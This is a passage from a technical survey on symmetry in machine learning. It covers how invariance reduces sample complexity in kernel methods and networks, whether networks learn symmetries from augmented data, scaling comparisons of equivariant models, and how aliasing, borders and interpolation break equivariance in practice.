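Among nonlinear predictors, kernel methods have the most complete theory. A kernel scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression predicts the answer for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, and a penalty on complicated functions keeps it from fitting noise. Very wide neural networks are closely related to kernel methods. Averaging a kernel's scores over the group makes the kernel invariant.

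In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) the symmetric split carries over to this setting. The gap between the ordinary predictor and its averaged version is at least

(σ² D + B) / (√n M + ρ/√n)².

M is a bound on the kernel's scores, ρ is the strength of the penalty, and B is a non-negative term that depends on the target. D is an effective dimension that replaces dim A, and it equals the mean square, over pairs of random inputs, of the part of the kernel that averages to zero over the group. For large n the bound falls like 1/n, as in linear regression. The bound is positive whenever the kernel can represent any non-invariant function, so an ordinary kernel predictor cannot become fully invariant unless n is large compared with D. The result requires an invariant target, an input distribution that the group leaves unchanged, and a bounded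 kernel that has the same average over the group whichever of its two arguments is transformed.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) expresses the gain as a number of examples. It considers inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and groups that permute the coordinates. If the error bound for the ordinary kernel after n examples is C n⁻ᵃ, the bound for the invariant kernel is C (n/ν)⁻ᵃ, with the same constants C and a, as though it had n/ν examples. The factor ν is at most 1 and approaches 1 divided by the size of the group as n grows. In this bound, invariance therefore multiplies the effective number of examples by nearly the size of the group when data is abundant, and by less when data is scarce.

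Counting polynomials shows why. With three inputs and all six reorderings, the symmetry reduces the number of free weights as follows.

| Degree | Products of that degree | Weights left free | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.0-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.0-fold |
| 10 | 66 | 14 | 4.7-fold |
| 100 | 5,151 | 884 | 5.8-fold |

The reduction approaches six only at high degrees. At low degrees, many products, such as x₁² or x₁x₂x₃, are unchanged by some of the reorderings, so their orbits have fewer than six members. A learner with few examples can fit only the simple, low-degree part of the target, where the symmetry removes less. Bietti and colleagues do the corresponding count for spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of the waves in Fourier analysis.

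The saving reaches its full size sooner when the group moves its inputs further. Swapping two coordinates out of a hundred barely changes an input, and a smooth function gives nearly the same answer, so this symmetry helps only when the learner is fitting fine detail. A cyclic shift moves every coordinate, so for the d cyclic shifts the saving approaches d quickly. If the coordinates fall into blocks of length b and each block shifts separately, the saving approaches the much larger b^(d/b), but slowly when the blocks are short. For all permutations it approaches d!, also slowly. In a small experiment by Bietti and colleagues, with 12 coordinates and up to 5,000 examples, the improvement came later for blocks of two (64 transformations) than for blocks of six (36 transformations).

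Even the full saving in examples may reduce the error only modestly. If all we know about the target, besides its symmetry, is that it does not change too abruptly, the error in d dimensions falls with the number of examples n like n to the power −2/(d + 1). In 19 dimensions the exponent is −0.1, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many examples, and a group with 1,024 members would only halve the error bound. Bietti and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on this asymptotically.

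Continuous groups can change the exponent in the rate at which error falls with more examples. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) found that a finite group multiplies the effective number of examples by its size, while a continuous group lowers the dimension of the space on which the target must be learned. For example, a function on a sphere that is invariant to rotation about the vertical axis depends only on latitude, so a two-dimensional problem becomes one-dimensional.

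### Trained nonlinear networks

Kernel methods compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, while a neural network changes its features as it trains. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed training with changing features exactly in a simplified model. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, labels inputs with P positions. Two student networks learn to reproduce these labels by gradient descent, using each example once. The convolutional student applies one filter at all P positions. The locally connected student reads the same windows of the input but has a separate filter at each position, so it must learn the shift symmetry from data.

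When the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected student needs exactly P times as many examples as the convolutional one to reach the same error, throughout training. This is because every position contributes to the shared filter's update at each step, while each separate filter is updated only from its own position. The factor P is also the size of the group of shifts on a ring of P positions. The result is exact in the limit of many features per position, and simulations with 1,000 features and four positions agreed with it.

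Neighbouring parts of real images resemble each other, and in the model such correlation reduces the convolutional student's advantage. With four positions, a correlation of 0.5 between them and the same learning rate for both students, the locally connected student learned faster. The difference is easier to see with noisy labels, which leave each student with a residual error after long training at a small fixed learning rate. By Mori and Weber's formulas, the convolutional student's residual error is about 3.2 times the locally connected student's when there are six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and teacher weights with a mean square of 1. The convolutional student has a single filter, so when the inputs at different positions are alike, its mistakes are alike too and add up, while the locally connected student's separate filters make unrelated mistakes that partly cancel.

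This comparison slightly disadvantages the convolutional student, which does better with a lower learning rate. When Mori and Weber tuned the rate separately for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student did better only after short training on strongly correlated inputs, and the convolutional student did better after long training. The model is also far from a practical network, since it has a single filter and normally distributed inputs, and every pair of positions has the same correlation, however far apart they are.

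*Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related model with independent inputs. It studies targets whose structure gives gradient descent little signal at the start of training. For these targets, exploiting the symmetry divides the number of examples needed to find the relevant features by the number of patches in the input.

The saving can also vanish. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions*, studied two-layer networks made invariant by averaging over a group of size |G|. Their bound on the error due to the network's limited width contains a factor δ, which measures how much this averaging shrinks a neuron's mean squared output and ranges from about 1/|G| to about 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 for one of an image's four orientations and 0 for the others. Its mean squared output is 64/4 = 16. The averaged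 neuron outputs 2 for every orientation, so its mean squared output is 4 and the ratio is 1/4. If a neuron outputs 8 for all four orientations, averaging changes nothing and the ratio is 1. The value of δ depends on the group, the nonlinearity and the weights the network may use.

In the kernel analysis, the ordinary and the invariant method can approximate an invariant target equally well, so symmetry helps only in estimating the target from limited data. In Yang and Zhu's analysis, symmetry instead tightens the bound on the approximation error and leaves the bound on the estimation error unchanged. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) partly supports the kernel analysis, since it finds that ordinary networks with rectifiers reach the expected approximation rates on invariant targets without built-in symmetry. But rates ignore constant factors, so the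 approximation errors of networks with and without built-in symmetry could still differ by a factor such as δ. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) attributes the benefit to the smaller set of functions that an equivariant network can represent, and finds that the benefit persists even when the equivariant network is larger than the ordinary one.

Few studies have directly measured how much training data a built-in symmetry saves. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks to classify points in a ring-shaped region whose labels alternate with the angle, so the pattern repeats every 360/n degrees. The invariant network averages its output over the n rotations. Adly recorded how many examples each network needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy for seven values of n from 1 to 12. If invariance reduces the number of examples needed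 by a factor of n, a plot of the saving against n on logarithmic axes has a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious of two uncertainty intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more finely spaced dataset sizes gave −0.82. The estimate also fell from 0.96 to 0.14 when the required accuracy rose from 70 to 85 per cent. These data are too noisy to confirm or refute the theory.

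### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the target has the symmetry. If it does not, the part of the target that lacks the symmetry sets a minimum error for any predictor that has it. Suppose the true answer in the two-number example is 2x₁ + x₂. The remainder is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, with a mean square of 0.5, so no swap-invariant predictor can get its error below 0.5, however many examples it sees. The clearest finding of Adly's experiment was that a network that averaged over the same number of rotations, but by the wrong angle, needed more data than a network with no constraint.

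Built-in symmetry does not make every learning problem tractable. Mori and Weber report that Kiani, Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that some classes of equivariant networks, including convolutional ones, remain hard to learn. For a broad family of algorithms that use the data only through averages, the computation needed to learn them grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

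The theorems on sample savings also compare a symmetric learner with the same learner without the symmetry, given the same number of examples. In linear regression and in Elesedy's bound, the symmetric learner's guaranteed advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows, so an ordinary network with enough data could in principle perform almost as well as an equivariant one on inputs like those it was trained on.

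## Can an ordinary network learn the symmetry from data instead?

An ordinary network may learn symmetric weights even though its layers do not require them. The usual way to encourage this is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. If every training example appears in every pose, the network only has to handle new examples in familiar poses. The task is harder when the data are only partly symmetric, for example when most kinds of object appear from all sides but one kind appears from only some.

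### A digit with one pose missing

Perin and Deny set up this situation with handwritten digits. They made N copies of each MNIST image, rotated by multiples of 360/N degrees, and removed only the upright images of one class, say the 5s, from the training data. A network that had learned from the other nine classes that rotation never changes a digit's label would recognise an upright 5. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on this data, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten classes.

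With eight angles, all three networks were about as accurate on new images in familiar poses as on the training images, but much less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not close the gap, but adding more angles did. The nearest remaining poses of a 5 are 45 degrees from upright with eight angles and would be 10 degrees away with 36, so the improvement may only reflect the missing image looking more like its neighbours.

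### Why neighbouring poses decide the outcome

Perin and Deny's theory supports that reading. It treats a very wide network as a kernel method, which predicts labels from similarity scores between images. Suppose the dataset contains one image from class A, labelled +1, and one from class B, labelled −1, each in all N rotations. If the 2N images are arranged in a ring, alternating between the classes, and the score of two images depends only on how many places apart they are, then the matrix K of all the scores is circulant. The task is to predict the label of one image from the rest.

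1. In kernel regression without a penalty, the error on a left-out image i is [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of all the labels.
2. Multiplying a wave that runs around the ring by a circulant matrix only rescales the wave, by a factor λ that depends on its frequency. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on form the fastest possible wave. If λ_N is the factor for this wave, then K⁻¹y = y/λ_N.
3. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ over all 2N waves.

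The size of the error is therefore (1/λ_N) divided by the average of 1/λ. If the error is below 1, the prediction has the correct sign.

With two poses per class, the formula is easy to work out by hand. Let each image have a score of 1 with itself, a with the other pose of its class, and b with each of the two images of the other class. The four factors are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and λ_N = 1 + a − 2b. Suppose the missing image belongs to class A, so its true label is +1.

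| Score with its own class (a) | Score with the other class (b) | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

When a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the missing image is more similar to class B than to the remaining pose of its own class, and the prediction is wrong. Lowering b to 0.05 separates the classes and corrects the sign. Raising a to 0.8, which is the effect of sampling the rotations more densely, also corrects it. A learner that had extracted the symmetry from class B, which appears in both poses, would be right in all three rows.

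Real digits do not form such a regular ring, so Perin and Deny average the matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant. The resulting estimate tracked the exact kernel error across the pairs of digits they sampled. They then extended the estimate to ten classes with 13 images each and compared it with a trained network with two hidden layers. For both the estimate and the network, accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of angles, with no jump that would suggest the network had learned the symmetry. The theory does not fully describe networks of ordinary width, which, unlike kernel methods, change their features during training.

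The formula also covers built-in symmetry. An invariant network gives all poses of an image the same features, so a = 1. One of the factors, 1 − a, is then zero, which makes the average of 1/λ infinite and the error zero. This is the case for shifted images in a convolutional network that ends in global pooling. If a fully connected layer replaces the pooling, the guarantee disappears, even though the convolutions below it are still equivariant. Perin and Deny found that such a network generalised poorly to missing shifts. On rotated digits, the pooled network had surprisingly low errors, which the theory described less well. Perin and Deny speculate that the network picks up local patterns that an image shares with its rotated copies.

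### What a transformer learns from a few transformed copies

Santos-Escriche and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different kind of input, point clouds, which are sets of points sampled from three-dimensional objects. Their transformer had about 51,000 weights and two blocks with one attention head each, and it took the coordinates of each point as one token. They trained it to classify furniture and other household objects from the ModelNet10 dataset, and five synthetic shapes such as a sphere, a torus and two linked tori. Each training object came with a limited number of randomly transformed copies.

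On ModelNet10 the transformer needed only a few copies to become nearly invariant to shifts and to changes of scale. Rotations took more copies, and combinations of shifts and rotations, with or without scaling, were harder still. Transformations that distort angles, such as stretching and shearing, were the hardest, even with many copies. Ambiguous labels cannot explain this last failure, because it also occurred with the synthetic shapes, such as the torus, which is still a torus after stretching.

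The learned invariance extended beyond the training range. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on rotations of less than 90 degrees and tested on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees. They trained on shifts of 0–1.5 units and tested on shifts of 1.5–3 units, with objects that fit between −1 and 1 on each axis. For enlargement, they trained on factors of 1–1.5 and tested on factors of 1.5–2. The invariance carried over best for enlargement and worst for shifts. On rotations, the transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, which has a module for turning its input to a standard pose. DeepSets, which processes each point separately before summing the results, did little better than guessing on the larger shifts.

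The trained networks contained recognisable mechanisms for each symmetry:

- **Rotation.** The attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ has the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which rotation leaves unchanged. The network can manage with less, because attention weights depend only on the differences between the scores in a row. In the trained networks, the weights hardly changed when the object rotated.
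- **Translation.** Attention concentrated on a single point, often the same one in all shifted copies of an object. The layer's output also pointed against the vector to which the network adds it, which amounts to subtracting a landmark. Points at 2, 5 and 6 minus a landmark at 2 become 0, 3 and 4. After a shift of 10 they are at 12, 15 and 16, and subtracting 12 gives 0, 3 and 4 again. Small models without the addition step could not become shift-invariant and solve the task.
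- **Scale.** Transformers normalise each token by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their spread, which cancels a common factor. The unnormalised numbers also bypass this step, but the attention outputs added to them were larger and so reduced their influence.

A network that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is also invariant to their combinations, so the difficulty with combinations must lie in learning them. Santos-Escriche and colleagues offer three explanations. Shifts and rotations have three dimensions each but six together, so the same number of random copies covers the combinations more thinly. The same attention layers must satisfy several conditions at once. The small errors in each approximate invariance can also add up. The study did not separate these causes, and it covered only small networks on point clouds.

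### Do the two results conflict?

The transformer's test was in one way more demanding, since no class appeared at the larger rotations. Its success probably depends on how the input is represented. Rotating a point cloud multiplies every token by the same matrix, which leaves the inner products between tokens unchanged. Attention is computed from inner products, so a simple choice of weights gives exact invariance. Rotating an image moves brightness values from pixel to pixel and from patch to patch, and neither a fully connected network nor a vision transformer has a simple way to undo that. Such networks treat a rotated digit as a different image until the training data include enough intermediate poses to connect the two.

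On this account, whether an ordinary network extrapolates depends on how simply its architecture can express the symmetry. Neither group ran the other's test, so this remains an inference. Perin and Deny draw a stronger general conclusion, that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture does not already contain. That is hard to reconcile with a transformer that learns to subtract a landmark and so handles shifts larger than any in its training data. A theory with fixed similarity scores also could not describe this learning, because the network has to build the new features during training.

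In a study of fluid flow, the same networks learned some symmetries from data but not others. Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, without augmentation, to predict the next state of a simulated flow. Both became nearly equivariant to shifts, with a median relative error of about one per cent or less, even though the starting conditions were not equally likely at every position. In a second dataset, the starting conditions were symmetric under a half turn and two reflections but not under quarter turns, and the networks learned only the symmetries already present.

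Amarel and colleagues explain the difference by whether a weight update that reduces the error on one example also reduces it on the transformed example. They measure this by the overlap between the gradients for the two examples, which is complete in an exactly equivariant network with a symmetric loss. In their networks, the overlap was positive across shifts and weak for the transformations that the networks failed to learn. They mostly measured it at a single point late in training, so the results show that overlap and learned symmetry occur together, but not which causes the other.

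### Augmentation against exact symmetry

If the group is known, augmentation can supply the missing poses. In a small experiment from June 2026, reported in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang measured how much this achieves. Wang trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action. The training scenes covered only part of the range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees, and the test scenes covered the rest. Wang divided the error at unseen orientations by the error at the trained ones, so a ratio of 1 means perfect transfer. The unseen error is measured at the worst new orientation for the first two tests in the table and averaged over random rotations for the robot arm.

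| Test | Equivariant network | Ordinary network, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pushing task in two dimensions | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Synthetic point clouds in three dimensions | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Recorded movements of a real robot arm | 1.00 | 11.4 |

The ordinary networks had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights as the equivariant ones. Augmentation over the whole group reduced their ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46, so most of the gap in the table comes from leaving the other orientations out of the training data.

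The equivariant ratio of 1.00 follows from the proof that equivariance transfers error exactly, so Wang treats it mainly as a check on the code. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the error. With 512 training examples, the equivariant network's error on the three-dimensional task was a mediocre 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes. Wang ran everything on a laptop, and the robot data came from only 40 recordings.

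Exact equivariance may still matter when a prediction feeds into a decision. In the pushing task, Wang paired each of 48 problems with rotated copies and used a planner that was also rotation-equivariant. The equivariant model's final angle error did not change between the copies, while the ordinary model's error grew by 3.7 degrees on average (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.0). In a separate comparison, an ordinary model trained on augmented data came closer to the equivariant model but still did 7 per cent worse at the unseen orientations.

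### Does the advantage last at scale?

Augmentation is easy to program, and ordinary transformers run efficiently on current hardware, so built-in symmetry might stop being worthwhile given enough data and computation. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of this idea. The networks predicted the motion of colliding rigid objects, a problem that stays the same when the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, is shifted, rotated or mirrored. The study compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at equal amounts of training computation, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

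With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. Both losses fell as a power of the budget, with exponents of 0.236 and 0.268, whose uncertainty intervals overlap. By the fitted formula, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. But this count is idealised. Two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, so its advantage in running time could be much smaller.

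In a second series of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the amount of computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the dataset size. With small datasets, which the networks went through thousands of times, augmentation let an ordinary transformer match the equivariant one. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model kept its lead.

A later study found that the lead can grow with scale. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on 34 million molecular configurations to predict energies and the forces on atoms. All the networks pass information between neighbouring atoms, but they treat geometry differently. For each network, the table gives the exponent with which loss falls as computation grows and the factor by which computation must increase to halve the loss.

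| Network | Treatment of geometry | Exponent | Computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | ×132 |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | ×55 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | ×15 |
| eSEN | Rotating features of higher order than vectors | 0.403 | ×5.6 |

The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours on identical hardware. Augmentation did not change the exponent. When they trained the unconstrained network on one per cent of the data for 100 passes, it eventually overfitted without augmentation, but with augmentation its exponent was again about 0.14. Adding a loss term that penalised errors on five rotated copies of each molecule also left the exponent unchanged, and training took six times as much computation.

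Symmetry alone cannot explain the table. The three constrained networks all respect rotation, yet their exponents run from 0.173 to 0.403, and within eSEN the exponent improved again when the maximum order of the features rose from 2 to 4. Richer geometric features seem to matter as well as the constraint. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that rotations have only three dimensions, while a molecule has three coordinates per atom, so the reduction in dimension that theory predicts looks too small to explain such a change. Their unconstrained baseline differs from Brehmer and colleagues'. It was a simpler message-passing network, because ordinary transformers were unstable to scale on this task. Model size was limited to what fitted on a single graphics processor.

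*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers trained on about 100 million examples per task from particle physics. The examples are jets, the sprays of particles that collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce, and a network has to identify which particle started each jet. The relevant symmetry is the Lorentz group of special relativity, which contains rotations and changes to a viewpoint moving at constant velocity. The beam and the detector break this symmetry, so the equivariant networks also receive reference vectors that let them learn the departures from it. Favaro and colleagues trained networks of up to five sizes and extrapolated the test loss to unlimited size.

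| Task | Ordinary transformer | Lorentz-equivariant transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarks against ordinary jets | 0.2335 | 0.2196 |
| Ten kinds of jet | 0.4030 | 0.3706 |
| Flavour of the original quark | 0.4203 | 0.4198 |

The equivariant column shows results for L-GATr-slim, the best of the designs. Its advantage almost vanishes for quark flavour, where the useful evidence is how far particle tracks lie from the collision point. The networks receive these distances as plain numbers that do not transform, so building in the symmetry helps little. On the ten-class task, the advantage was largest when the networks received only the particles' momenta.

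Computing time also affects the choice. With a limit of about a millisecond per jet on one type of processor core, the ordinary transformer did better on the first two tasks, but L-GATr-slim did better when more time was allowed. Training on the ten-class data took 9 hours for the ordinary transformer, 16 for L-GATr-slim and 57 for a more general equivariant design. Favaro and colleagues had optimised the code for the first two.

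More weights and training data can partly make up for not building in the symmetry. On a smaller top-quark benchmark, an ordinary network with 423 million weights, pretrained on about a billion jets, was 94.4 per cent accurate. L-GATr-slim reached 94.5 per cent with 48 million weights and 100 million jets. At a threshold that keeps 30 per cent of the top quarks, the larger network let through fewer background jets, about one in 3,500 compared with about one in 3,100 for L-GATr-slim.

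### AlphaFold 3

The best-known move away from built-in equivariance is AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the joint structure of proteins, nucleic acids and small molecules. In AlphaFold 2, the module that placed the atoms was equivariant to rotations and shifts. AlphaFold 3 replaced it with a diffusion module that works on raw coordinates without any equivariant processing (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). The diffusion module learns to recover true atom positions from noisy ones, and it generates a structure by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

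Abramson and colleagues left equivariance out of AlphaFold 3 for practical reasons. Removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced accuracy only modestly, and its representation of proteins was awkward to extend to general molecules. They found that the new architecture did not need equivariance and omitted it for simplicity. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but so much else changed between the two systems that the comparison is weak evidence of whether equivariance helps or hurts. They report no equivariant version of the new module trained with the same data and computation.

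AlphaFold 3 still relies on augmentation for the symmetry. It randomly rotates and shifts the noisy structure before each denoising step, in both training and generation, and its training loss aligns the prediction with the true structure before comparing them. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* points out a theoretical weakness: because of the alignment, a network could return a memorised structure in one fixed orientation, whatever the orientation of its input, and still have a training loss near zero. Each generation step combines the current coordinates with the prediction, so the structure would be distorted if their orientations differed. An equivariant denoiser cannot fail in this way, because its output rotates with its input.

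Several later molecular models have also replaced built-in equivariance with transformers trained on augmented data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that these models succeed partly because molecular problems involve rotations and shifts, which transformers learn easily from coordinates. If so, their success is weak evidence that augmentation would work for other symmetries or kinds of input.

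## When is built-in symmetry inexact or harmful?

Equivariance guarantees assume ideal layers and symmetric data, but in practice one of these assumptions often fails. A network can be less symmetric than its design suggests because an image has a limited number of pixels and ends at a border. If the data favour some poses over others, an equivariant network discards useful information.

### Keeping every second position

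Convolutional networks usually shrink their feature maps by keeping only every second position, which breaks equivariance to one-pixel shifts. The table shows the result of applying this step to the filtered signal from the first worked example, whose ends are joined.

| Input | Filter output | Positions 0, 2 and 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1, −1, 7, 3, 0, 0 | −1, 7, 0 | 7 |
| Shifted one place | 0, −1, −1, 7, 3, 0 | 0, −1, 3 | 3 |
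| Shifted two places | 0, 0, −1, −1, 7, 3 | 0, −1, 7 | 7 |

A shift of two places moves the kept values along by one, as equivariance requires. But a shift of one place moves the 7 to a discarded position, and the kept values change from (−1, 7, 0) to (0, −1, 3), which is not a shifted copy. Global max pooling doesn't fix this, because the maximum has dropped from 7 to 3. A network that halves its feature maps five times is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

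The cause is aliasing, in which a coarse grid records fast variation as slower variation. If we keep every second pixel of a wave that completes three cycles over eight pixels, we get the values 1, 0, −1, 0, which are also the values of a wave that completes one cycle over the same eight pixels. If the original wave moves one pixel to the right, the kept values become −0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0.7, which match the slow wave moved three pixels to the left.

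Anti-aliasing blurs the feature map before discarding positions, which removes much of the fast variation. In the table's example, the maximum is 7 for the original and 3 for the one-place shift. Averaging each value with its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, changes these maxima to 4 and 3.25.

The rectifier also causes aliasing. It commutes with whole-pixel shifts, but real objects and cameras also move by fractions of a pixel. A wave with the values 1, 0, −1, 0 has the values 0.7, 0.7, −0.7, −0.7 after moving half a pixel. Rectifying gives 1, 0, 0, 0 before the move and 0.7, 0.7, 0, 0 after it. The sum changes from 1 to 1.4, although moving a pattern should not change its sum. Cutting off the negative half of the wave creates sharp corners, which vary too fast for the grid to represent.

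Normalisation layers, which rescale features to a standard spread, can have the same effect. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) measured this on features from a trained network. Rescaling each position separately preserved equivariance to whole-pixel shifts but not to sub-pixel ones. Batch and instance normalisation, which use averages over all positions, preserved both.

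### Borders and interpolation

The shifts above wrap around, but when a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the image and a new one enters on the other side. Filters at the edge also read padding, usually zeros, in place of the missing neighbours. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) includes a small test of a network with two convolutional layers, global pooling and no downsampling. On 100 small photographs, 85 per cent of one-pixel shifts left the predicted class unchanged. Changes were most common for diagonal shifts, which lose both a row and a column.

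Rotations cause a further problem because they can move pixels off the grid. A turn of 45 degrees moves the pixel one step right of the centre to (0.71, 0.71), which lies between four pixels. Software must then estimate the brightness at each grid point from nearby values, and this interpolation loses detail. For example, moving the one-dimensional signal (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours gives (0, 0, 2, 2, 0), and moving that half a pixel back gives (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) instead of the original. Interpolated transformations therefore violate a requirement of group actions, that a transformation and its inverse cancel exactly. A later section covers a similar error in memories that move at a limited set of velocities.

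*Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) proves that its rotation-equivariant convolutions have no equivariance error on a continuous image, but that on a pixel grid the error depends on the pixel spacing. So even networks designed for exact rotation invariance show some error when measured. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) uses this error as a baseline and reports only how far other networks differ from it.

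Rotating a square image also pushes its corners out of view. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a method that turns each image to a standard pose before classifying it. The method was not exactly invariant, because the missing corners can change which pose it chooses.

### How equivariant are trained image classifiers?

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the predictions of standard networks up to 30 per cent of the time. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, then measured the equivariance error of 410 image classifiers. Their method moves the input by a small distance t and calculates how fast the output changes at t = 0. If the output is a grid, the method first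 moves it back by t. An exactly equivariant network gives zero. The total error splits into contributions from individual layers, which later layers can amplify or weaken.

In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest source was cutting the image into patches, which amounts to filtering it and keeping one position per patch. More accurate classifiers had lower equivariance errors, and at equal accuracy the convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than the transformers. Adding blur to the downsampling steps of a 50-layer residual network noticeably reduced its equivariance error, but larger models, more data and better training methods lowered error more. This learned equivariance weakened on unfamiliar images, with larger errors on test images than on training images, and the largest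 on microscope slides and retina scans.

These results describe the networks' outputs. The inner layers behave differently. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, found that the intermediate features of convolutional networks were more equivariant to shifts and rotations than those of transformers. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, scored how well a linear map can relate a layer's features before and after a small rotation, shift and change of scale. In an 18-layer residual network, the score was about 0.95 in early layers. In deeper layers it was about 0.45, or 0.62 if the network had trained on transformed copies of its training images.

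More training data has not removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cropped 224-by-224-pixel images from slightly larger ones and moved the crop by one pixel, so that the content at the edges changed as it does when a camera moves. They tested two large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and AFC, a convolutional network with alias-free layers designed for shifts that wrap around. For each image, they used the network's features to find the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match.

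| Network | Same most similar image after every one-pixel shift (%) | Same label after every one-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 57.0 | 85.4 |
| DINOv2 | 62.4 | 93.5 |
| AFC | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 95.1 | 98.8 |

The similarity test is strict because a tiny change in the features can swap the order of two almost equally similar images. Labels were more stable, but for about one image in fifteen, at least one shift by a single pixel still changed DINOv2's label.

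The last row shows a remedy that needs no retraining, a form of canonicalisation for shifts. A fixed scoring function rates every possible smaller crop of the image, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the network. After a small shift, the same crop is usually still available and scores highest, so the network receives identical pixels. The method reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent on a sample of 1,000 images.

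Redesigned layers can also make a network almost exactly equivariant to shifts that wrap around, as *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) showed for a transformer. It replaces ordinary attention with Q f(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. Each entry of KᵀV is a sum over all positions, so it stays the same when K and V shift together. Multiplying by Q then gives an output that shifts with the input, whatever function f is. For each nonlinearity, the network moves to a finer grid, applies the nonlinearity, removes the fast variation and returns to the original grid.

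Michaeli and Soudry compared their network with the unmodified transformer and with adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling shrinks a map by choosing which positions to keep based on their values. For instance, it can keep either the even or the odd positions, whichever hold the larger values. In the worked example, it would keep (−1, 7, 0) both before and after the one-place shift.

| Transformer | Accuracy (%) | Same label after a whole-pixel shift (%) | Same label after a half-pixel shift (%) | Training time (hours) |
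|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 487 |

The alias-free network lost almost no accuracy, but training took seven times as long, mainly because the network repeatedly changes grids. The theory covers only shifts that wrap around and use an idealised form of interpolation. On more realistic shifts, the network was not exactly consistent, though it was more consistent than the other transformers in the comparison.

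### When the data have a preferred pose

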